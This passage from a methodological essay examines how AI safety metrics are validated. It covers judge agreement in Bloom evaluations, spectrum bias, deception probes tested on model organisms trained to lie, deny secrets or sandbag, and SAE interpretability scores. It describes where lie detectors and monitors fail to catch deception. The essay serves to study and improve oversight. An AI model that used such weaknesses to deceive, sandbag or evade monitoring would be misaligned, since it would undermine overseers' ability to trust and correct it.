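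Gupta and colleagues ran one test on ordinary models, ranking four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when it was meant to be a neutral judge. The order matched that of an evaluation Anthropic had published earlier. A random ranking of four models would match only 1 time in 24. But the team had given Bloom examples modelled on the earlier evaluation, so the match mainly shows that Bloom can reproduce an existing test. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably when the evaluator had more or less time to reason.

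### Forty transcripts and eleven judges

All of these rates depend on the judge. To test it, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 language models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.47, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B had 0.23.

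With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the best judge's 0.86 runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. That score is also likely to be somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 11 results. Gupta and colleagues point out that the two leaders had another advantage, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The team finished the instructions before labelling the 40 transcripts, so the labels did not shape the instructions directly.

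Bloom's validation used transcripts chosen from across the range of behaviour scores. This is a good way to test a judge on every kind of case, but it spreads the scores more widely than a typical evaluation of a well-behaved model, where most transcripts score near the bottom. Petrova and Burden's judge study, by contrast, used mostly borderline conversations. With only three or four transcripts per behaviour, some of Bloom's correlation could also come from differences between behaviours. A judge that gave every blackmail transcript a high score and every flattery transcript a low one could do well without distinguishing severe blackmail from mild blackmail.

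Opus 4.1 agreed with people most closely at the two ends of the scale. Gupta and colleagues care most about agreement there because they usually apply a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present, and clear cases need to fall on the right side of it. This focus is reasonable when nearly all transcripts are clear cases. But the threshold is 7 out of 10, so transcripts that score 6 or 7 are the most likely to be misclassified. If a model produces 100 transcripts, of which 10 are clearly bad and 20 are borderline, two judges who agree on every clear case could still report elicitation rates of 10% and 30%.

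Agreement is also closer at the ends partly because the team grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). If a judge is two points off on a transcript that people score 1, its score is still in the low band, but if it is two points off on one that people score 5, its score falls outside the medium band. When the team ran the same scenarios five times, scores also varied most for those with middling averages, because small changes in the conversation could push the score either way.

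### The sickest of the sick

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name *spectrum bias*. A test's accuracy depends on how ill the patients are and how healthy the controls are. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that when researchers recruit the two groups separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Very ill patients are easier to detect, and very healthy controls produce fewer false positives.

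The usual measure of accuracy in this research is the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. A test that catches 90% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy ones has odds of 9 to 1 in the sick and 1 to 9 in the healthy, so its ratio is 81. Pavlou and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Lijmer and others of 184 studies, in which designs with separately recruited controls gave odds ratios three times as high as those that tested a realistic group of patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the ratio of 81 were three times too high, the true ratio would be 27, and the test would catch about 84% of sick people and clear about 84% of healthy ones.

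Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise on 487 other studies. Comparing severe cases with healthy controls multiplied the odds ratio by 4.9, but only five studies used that design, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 37. Other designs with separate controls multiplied it by only 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). The inflation from comparing severe cases with healthy controls was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for an alcohol questionnaire. The bias is therefore real, but nobody can correct for it by dividing by a standard number.

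Sometimes the inflation does not appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reports that leaving out the four of nine studies with separate control groups hardly changed the pooled accuracy. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), a review of AI systems for detecting dead bone in the hip, accuracy was higher in the four studies whose controls had other diseases than in the eight with healthy controls. The two sets of studies may have differed in many other ways, so this is not strong evidence that harder controls raise a test's measured accuracy.

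### From AUROC to false alarms

Tests of misbehaviour detectors usually report *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is as vulnerable to spectrum bias as a correlation is. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for honest transcripts, blatant lies and subtle lies, but blatant lies score 4 standard deviations higher than honest transcripts on average and subtle lies score 1 higher.

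| Lies in the test set | AUROC | Lies caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant only | 0.998 | 95% |
| Half blatant, half subtle | 0.88 | 52% |
| Subtle only | 0.76 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row. Leaving out honest transcripts that look suspicious would raise the AUROC further.

AUROC also does not depend on how common lies are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones. On a test set that is half bad, its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99%. If a company then runs it on a million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is bad, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is then 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

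For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000. To show that a detector is that good, a team would need to run it on about 33,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm. A reviewer can accept a precision of 0.9% if checking an alarm is quick, since reading about 10,000 transcripts is far easier than reading a million. That precision would be a poor basis for shutting down a model automatically.

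A high AUROC can also hide weak performance at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a test on AI agents that use software tools under pressure. A detector for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when it allowed them on 1%.

### Deception probes on harder cases

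That detector was a deception *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that one such probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identified a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After correction, the probe caught 73.2%.

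Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on trained ones. They trained 13 organisms, each to deny a secret. One fabricates citations on AI-safety questions, and another assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on these organisms. The first is Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe, the second is a probe that reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?", and the third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50.

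| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the standard probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance. Its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary requests, no longer worked.

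Cooney and colleagues tested whether the training or the type of secret was responsible by giving untrained models the gender secret through a system prompt. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training seems to have made the lies harder to detect. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted models. The difference between trained and prompted models matters for Bloom because all ten of its organisms were prompted.

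An organism may also not be lying at all, because a model trained to deny a secret may have learned the denial as a reflex, without holding any belief that contradicts it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of organisms and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their own organisms, they looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning, and for some they also tested whether it affected other tasks. For instance, a model that believes the user is female should choose feminine forms when translating sentences into languages where grammar depends on gender.

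The team acknowledges that this is circular. Proving that an organism is lying requires some way of detecting the lie, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect. The test also favours detectors that use the same evidence as the proof. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the team had chosen organisms whose reasoning showed that they were lying.

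Better probes have since recovered much of the lost performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts of many kinds and tested them on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Their main probe reached AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms at maths. Its median was no better than that of the much simpler method of asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

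Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may not believe its own secret, so its denials may not be lies. In support of this, the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the underperformance into the conversation. As with self-promotion in Bloom, a failure led the researchers to question the label, and they had separate evidence for doing so. Researchers rarely question labels when a metric succeeds, and checking them only after failures will tend to make the metric look better.

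The team also tested lies that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Chinese models often repeat their government's line on politically sensitive questions, even when they appear to have learned the facts. All the probes separated truthful from deceptive answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, a judge had scored each answer for deception from 0 to 100, and the team kept only those above 90 or below 10. This is an extreme-group design, so the result applies to outright falsehoods and plainly truthful answers. Half-truths and evasions would probably be harder to classify. In the organism test, the team similarly kept only lies that a monitor could spot in the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag.

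Lie detectors can fail on new types of lie even when borderline cases have been removed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to recognise their own lies in 12 settings. AUROC reached 0.95 on types of lie in the training data but 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. A second pass over the labels, meant to remove borderline cases, changed about a quarter of them. Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

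*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related failure. Researchers often train probes to distinguish a model instructed to be honest from one instructed to deceive. When the models played a game in which they could lie, such probes did not consistently rank the actual lies higher.

### What else differs between the groups

Models built to misbehave usually differ from ordinary models in more than the intended behaviour, and a detector can succeed by picking up any of those differences. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors to spot *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) from a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest texts came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognise the model, and could separate two honest models just as readily.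 Lin and colleagues recommend testing on pairs of deceptive and honest texts from the same model, and including comparisons between honest models, where a good deception detector should find nothing.

Such controls are not always available. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model report what it has learned to do. Reports of sandbagging were more common in some models built to sandbag, but these models might have shared other features with the sandbagging models in the add-on's training data, such as their style of response. The study had no harmless models of the same type for comparison.

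The groups can also differ in how realistic their prompts are. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe trained to recognise when a model treats a prompt as a test. The probe classed every prompt in a commonly used insider-trading set as test-like, along with 94% of those in a sandbagging set. If the honest examples are everyday requests, a "deception" detector may be detecting whether a prompt looks like a test rather than whether the model is being deceptive.

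The training recipe matters even when two model organisms show the target behaviour equally often. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two organisms that each showed a planted quirk about 71% of the time. One repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation, while the other chatted normally. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words revealed the quirk more often in the one that chatted normally.

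The same pattern held across 19 organisms with such quirks. The better an organism had kept its general knowledge, the more easily the tool revealed its quirk (correlation 0.76). All 19 came from the same small model, so the usual confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.91, which assumes independent models, is too narrow. In a larger set of medical organisms with planted biases, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. Racial bias was easier to reveal in organisms that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to reveal in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Validating a method on organisms all built the same way may therefore overstate or understate how well it works on naturally trained models.

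Wang and colleagues recommend training model organisms on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of having them imitate example answers, because this does less damage to their other abilities. They also recommend checking those abilities before using an organism to test anything.

### Grading the misbehaviour

The most direct way to reduce spectrum bias is to include mild cases. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study in which police-style examiners tried to spot people who had taken drugs, some at three or six times the usual prescription dose. For every drug tested at two doses, the examiners were less accurate at the lower dose.

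An evaluator can vary how much a model misbehaves in a similar way. Wang and colleagues blended each organism's weights with those of the ordinary model it came from to make the organisms more realistic. Blending in different proportions also produces a series of models from harmless to fully biased, but the bias doesn't change evenly with the proportions. In one medical organism, a blend with 80% of the organism's changes was as biased as the unblended organism, and the bias dropped below the team's threshold only at 60% or less. The evaluator therefore has to measure how often each blend misbehaves, using prompts separate from the metric, instead of inferring it from the proportions.

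With several grades, a team can check whether the metric rises with the misbehaviour rate and separates neighbouring grades. The team can also calculate the correlation among the organisms alone, which removes the gap between organisms and ordinary models. In the invented example of 40 models, that correlation would have been zero. Five blends of a single model are closely related, though, so they are not five independent data points. A team should repeat the series with other base models and training recipes.

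Borderline transcripts should stay in the test set too. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unclear medical test result as an error instead of dropping the patient. In one analysis of heart scans, this gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the other ways of handling unclear scans. When the label itself is uncertain, as when a judge scores an answer 50 out of 100 for deception, neither verdict is clearly an error. The team can report those transcripts as a third group, along with their scores on the metric.

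Naturally occurring misbehaviour is the hardest to collect and the most informative. In medicine, the standard approach is to test every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, so that researchers can't pick the clear cases. Rutjes and colleagues found that odds ratios were about 1.5 times as high in studies that did not do this as in studies that did. The AI equivalent is to take every transcript from, say, one week of ordinary use.

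Reviewers can't read every transcript, so the team has to sample, which is difficult when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a detector scores 200,000 transcripts. Reviewers read the 500 with the highest scores and find 50 real cases, then read 1,000 of the others at random and find none. With 95% confidence, the rate among the others is no higher than about 3 in 1,000, so the detector could have missed up to about 600 cases. It may have found anywhere from about 8% to all of the misbehaviour. If the reviewers read 20,000 of the others and still found none, the lower limit would rise to about 63%.

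## Whether interpretability scores predict usefulness

Researchers can test a lie detector on a model built to lie, but they can't check their readings of a model's internal activity this way, because nobody has a full list of the concepts inside a real language model. Instead, they often score how easily another model can explain what they find, and hope that the explainable parts are also the useful ones. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether this holds for the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. One feature might respond to chemical names and another to the word "from".

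### One feature, two scores

The interpretability score comes from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. For each feature, a language model reads 15 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the active words marked, and writes a brief description. It then reads 14 new, unmarked excerpts and uses the description to predict which activate the feature. Two of these show the feature at its strongest, two are sampled with a weighting towards strong activity, and ten are random. The feature's score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct, and the SAE's score is the average over 100 features.

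This scale has a high baseline. If the feature is inactive in all ten random excerpts, a model that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.71. The baseline also depends on the SAE's density. The sparsest SAEs in the study have about 50 of their 16,384 features active at a time, and the densest have about 820. If activity were spread evenly, a feature would be active in about 6% of random excerpts for the sparsest SAEs and 66% for the densest, so the test differs considerably between them.

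The usefulness score measures *steering*, which means amplifying one feature while the model writes so that the text moves towards that feature's concept. For each of the same 100 features, the model answered ten instructions at six steering strengths. Five instructions were used to pick the best strength and the other five to score it. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

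Steering mostly failed. Each language model's average score was between 0.13 and 0.17, and the lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of answers must have scored zero.

### Ninety SAEs

Wang and colleagues trained one SAE for every combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE architectures and six sparsity levels. Across the 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% bootstrap interval 0.159 to 0.419). Someone who always chose the more interpretable of two SAEs would get the better one for steering 65% of the time.

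The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest. The table shows the result at each sparsity level, the range labeled "95% CI" in the paper, and an interval calculated with the formula given earlier for Kendall's coefficient.

| Features active at a time | SAEs | Correlation | Published "95% CI" | Interval around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 15 | 0.54 | −0.37 to 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.76 |
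| About 80 | 15 | 0.35 | −0.37 to 0.37 | −0.02 to 0.64 |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.39 to 0.37 | −0.20 to 0.52 |
| About 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.37 to 0.37 | −0.20 to 0.52 |
| About 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.39 to 0.37 | −0.55 to 0.17 |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.37 | −0.41 to 0.33 |

The published ranges come from a permutation test. The computer shuffles the steering scores among the 15 SAEs, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. Each range holds the middle 95% of the shuffled correlations, so it is centred on zero whatever the real correlation is. This is why the range in the top row does not contain its own estimate. An estimate outside its range is statistically significant, but the range does not show how large the true correlation might be.

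Six of the study's 14 subgroups (by architecture, sparsity and language model) have p-values below 0.05. The subgroup intervals in the table all contain zero, but they come from permutations, as a note above the table explains. A reader who misses the note will conclude that no subgroup shows a relation.

The intervals in the last column are wide, so the exact figures at each level are not very reliable, but the evidence for a decline is stronger. A test for any difference among the six levels gives a p-value of about 0.05, and a test for a steady trend gives about 0.002. Both tests treat the SAEs as independent, although the SAEs come from only three language models. The moving floor of the interpretability score could partly explain the decline.

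### A method from the study of generalization

A pooled correlation can be positive just because one design choice improves both scores. To address this, Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from research on *generalization*, the study of why networks that have learned their training examples also do well on new ones. Theorists had proposed many "complexity measures", numbers that should be higher when a network does much worse on new examples than on training examples. Most papers had tested these measures on only a few networks.

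In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. Their main experiment varied seven design choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three options for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They realised that a measure could score well across the whole pool while capturing very little. One that reflected only a network's depth, and ranked equally deep networks at random, would have a Kendall correlation of 0.362.

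They therefore proposed the *granulated Kendall coefficient*:

1. Pick one design choice, such as depth, and sort the networks into groups that are identical in every other respect. With seven choices and three options, this gives 729 groups of three.
2. Calculate Kendall's correlation within each group.
3. Average over the groups to get the coefficient for depth.
4. Repeat for the other choices and average the results.

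The depth-only measure drops from 0.362 to 0.11, because it now gets credit for only one choice in seven.

An invented example with six SAEs shows what the method can reveal.

| Language model | Sparsity | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| A | Medium | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| A | Low | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| B | High | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| B | Medium | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| B | Low | 0.80 | 0.20 |

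Nine of the 15 pairs combine an SAE from A with one from B, and in all nine the SAE with the higher interpretability score is also more useful. In the other six, the SAE with the higher interpretability score is less useful, so the pooled correlation is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20. The coefficient is 1 for the choice of language model and −1 for sparsity. A researcher who used interpretability to choose a sparsity level would be wrong every time, even though the pooled correlation is positive.

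The groups are small, so each one's result is crude. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) works through a case with two networks per group, where each group can score only 1 or −1. The final average is informative only if there are many groups.

Some well-regarded measures did badly on this test. One, based on a published theoretical bound, had a coefficient of −0.43 and the wrong sign for all seven choices. The best results came from measures of how far the network's weights can move before its accuracy drops, one of which had a coefficient of 0.52.

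Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging and looked at each measure's worst result instead. In the invented example, the final step averages 1 and −1 to get 0, which hides a perfect success and a complete failure. The team trained every network with ten random seeds, compared pairs of designs that differed in one choice, and dropped pairs whose difference was within the noise. Each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of designs for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

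That standard is harsh, since a measure that fails on one comparison in a thousand could still be useful. The breakdown by design choice is more practical. Most measures did well on changes in the amount of training data, but many failed on most changes in depth. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons passed the noise filter, so an average over all 4,000 would have consisted mostly of noise.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many of these measures are fragile because a small change to the learning rate can reverse a measure's trend while barely affecting the network's performance.

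### What the SAE study held fixed

Wang and colleagues describe their version as varying one choice at a time, but many of the pairs they compare differ in two. The group for each architecture, for example, contains 18 SAEs covering six sparsity levels and three language models, and 90 of its 153 pairs differ in both sparsity and language model. If only one choice varied within each group, the groups would contain six SAEs for sparsity, five for architecture and three for language model, and would use only 495 of the 4,005 pairs. The study's combined coefficient of 0.25 therefore does not show what happens when a researcher changes a single design choice.

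Among SAEs for the same language model, the correlation between interpretability and steering averages 0.33, slightly above the pooled correlation, so differences between language models do not explain the overall result. Among SAEs of equal sparsity, the average is 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better in 58% of pairs with equal sparsity and 66% of other pairs. Some of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences in sparsity, and the score is a weaker guide for someone who has already chosen a sparsity level.

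### After choosing the best features

Amplifying most features has little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues looked for the ones that have a larger effect. They amplified each feature after the words "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its next word changed. Steering with the features that caused the largest changes raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma-2-9B.

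The correlation with interpretability then fell to −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067). The paper concludes that for the most effective steering features, interpretability is at best irrelevant and may be harmful.

Range restriction does not fit as an explanation for the lower correlation. Dropping weak features could leave less variation to predict, but the study kept all 90 SAEs and their original interpretability scores, so the metric's spread did not change. Mild restriction would also not be enough. If the data were roughly normal, the spread would have to shrink to about a fifth of its original size to lower the correlation from 0.298 to even the top of the new interval.

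A more serious problem with the paper's interpretation is that the criterion changed between the first and second analyses, from each SAE's steering score to the percentage by which selection improved that score. Three hypothetical SAEs show how much this matters.

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 140% |
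| C | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

These SAEs rank in the same order on interpretability and steering, both before and after selection, yet interpretability's correlation with the gain is −1. SAEs that start low have more room to improve in percentage terms. If interpretability is unrelated to the percentage gain, an extra point of interpretability goes with about the same proportional rise in steering after selection as before. So we would expect a correlation of roughly zero if the original relation still held.

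The gains are also noisy. The team tried several sets of features for each SAE, some very small, and kept the set that steered best. Each feature had five scored answers, so a small set's score depends heavily on luck. The interpretability score was still based on 100 random features, which may have little in common with the selected ones.

A direct test would be to rescore interpretability on only the selected features and correlate those scores with the features' steering scores. Range restriction would be a concern, so the team would also need to report how much both scores vary before and after selection.

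### Networks that have learned nothing

If the interpretability score reflects what a language model has learned, it should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, the trained models and random copies had similar scores, especially when the models were larger. As a control, the team fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and its scores fell to about chance.

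The scores may have been accurate. A random network still receives the same input each time the word "Socrates" appears, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Consistent with this, features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. The score therefore measures how easily a model can describe a feature, not whether the feature does anything useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that SAEs with some components frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones.

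The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some words marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks in a public collection of these tests. Incorrectly marked examples had 3.6 marks on average, and correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule based on how many marks the incorrect examples carried, without using the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

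This flaw probably does not explain the results for random networks. Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, but a scorer that relied on the marks would also have done well on their noise control. Chen also found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and does not claim that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. The flaw does not affect Wang and colleagues' scores because SAEBench hides the marks during scoring.

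Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the features responsible for the most activity are systematically less interpretable than the rest, which averaging over features can also hide. In the typical SAE they studied, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands supplied 7.8% of the activity. A random sample of 100 features will usually miss most of these ten.

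Other measures of SAE quality offer little independent support. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the interpretability score to image models and found no correlation between it and the standard alternatives, or among those alternatives. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the average rank correlation between SAE metrics was 0.44 across very different SAEs but 0.08 across variants of one design.

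### When the pipeline matters more than the SAE

The interpretability score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them: the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. They tested four kinds of interpretability score on SAEs from two language models. In every case, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did. Architecture accounted for 11% at most, in a case where the choice of text accounted for 50%.

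The comparison is between four sources of variation and one, and it covers only a few SAEs. Some of the effect of changing the text may also be real, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But a new random draw from the same text should hardly matter, and it changed the scores a great deal. For detection, the kind of score closest to the one in SAEBench, the reliability of a single feature's score across draws was 0.18 in one language model and 0.07 in the other. Scores were much more stable when the descriptions were reworded, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93.

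Averages over many features are steadier. For one of the language models, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times, the average interpretability score had a standard deviation of 0.004. Changing the judge may not matter much either. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, rescored its features with a second judge and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with the original scores.

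Scoring one SAE repeatedly, however, does not show how much scores vary between training runs. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and the interpretability score was not one of them. Wang and colleagues trained only one SAE per combination, so their study cannot separate the effect of a design from random variation in training.

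### How noise lowers a correlation

An unreliable metric or criterion weakens a correlation, as the first section noted, because random error widens the spread of scores without adding to the covariance. Psychologists call this *attenuation*. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the criterion)

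If two properties of SAEs correlate at 0.60, and researchers measure them with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the expected correlation between the measurements is about 0.35. This is 0.60 multiplied by 0.59, the square root of 0.7 × 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding random noise to the quantity that the complexity measures were supposed to predict, then scoring the result as if it were another measure. This noisy oracle had a pooled Kendall correlation of 0.714 and a granulated coefficient of 0.487. With more noise, they fell to 0.438 and 0.256. Noise lowers the granulated coefficient more because networks that differ in only one respect tend to have similar values of the predicted quantity, so the same noise reverses more pairs. A low granulated coefficient can therefore mean that the comparisons are hard, and a noisy oracle shows how high a score was achievable.

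Both scores in Wang and colleagues' study contain this kind of noise. If a judge gets a feature right 84% of the time, the feature's score on 14 excerpts has a standard error of 0.10, although averaging 100 features removes most of this noise. The steering score is noisier. Each SAE's score is based on 500 answers, most of them zeros, so an SAE with an average score of 0.142 has a standard error of at least 0.016. Two such SAEs would have to differ by more than 0.04, or about 30% of their score, before luck became an unlikely explanation.

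The paper gives no reliability for either score at the level of whole SAEs, so any correction for measurement noise is a guess. If the data are roughly normal, a Kendall correlation of 0.298 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.45. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.7 in both scores would raise that to 0.64, and reliabilities of 0.5 would raise it to 0.90. The paper calls the correlation "relatively weak", which is true of the scores but may not be true of the underlying properties. A researcher who plans to choose SAEs by their interpretability scores should correct only for noise in the steering score, because the interpretability scores used to choose will be just as noisy. With a steering reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.54.

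Errors that affect both scores can raise a correlation instead. The steering judge checks each answer against the description from the interpretability test. If that description is wrong, the feature will probably score badly on both tests, even if it has a clear meaning and steers strongly. Some of the 0.298 correlation may therefore reflect the quality of the descriptions. Researchers could measure how much by having people write new descriptions for a sample of features and scoring steering against those.

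Measurement noise lowers a correlation on average, but chance in a small sample can raise it by more. A small study can therefore overstate a correlation, even though researchers sometimes defend such studies by arguing that noise could only have weakened the result. With ten SAEs, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant, so in the example above any significant result would overstate even the noise-free correlation of 0.60. Correcting for attenuation would increase the overstatement. An observed correlation of 0.65, divided by 0.59, gives 1.10, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

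## Whether the metric beats simpler predictors and holds for new models

The more metrics a team tries, the more likely it is to find one that fits by luck. In the earlier example of ten useless metrics, the chance was 40%. With eight models, a correlation beyond 0.707 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If a team tries 20 metrics that are unrelated to the criterion and to each other, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The best of the 20 will typically have a correlation of about 0.75, positive or negative. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the team would need a threshold of 0.90.

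A team that tests only one metric may still be choosing among many versions of it. Suppose the metric is the share of a model's transcripts that a probe flags as suspicious. Four layers, three prompts and three thresholds give 36 versions. If the team can also drop any one of eight models for looking odd, there are 324. The versions overlap heavily, so the risk of a good result by chance is lower than for 324 unrelated metrics, but no simple formula gives that risk.

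Scoring the same answers differently can reverse the sign of a correlation. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of AI agents at work and says whether each is safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* correlated 18 models' R-Judge scores with how well they avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, holding general knowledge constant. The correlation was 0.41 when the score was the share of safe records a model identified correctly, −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records identified correctly, and 0.19 when it was the average of the two.

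Early results from small pilots have the same problem, because teams are more likely to pursue the striking ones. In the same audit, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, seemed to trade off across the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated scores would produce. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested whether models that associate good words with helping others also choose to help others. The correlation was −0.63 in a pilot with eight models and 0.22 in the full study of 24, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.57.

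### Accounting for the search

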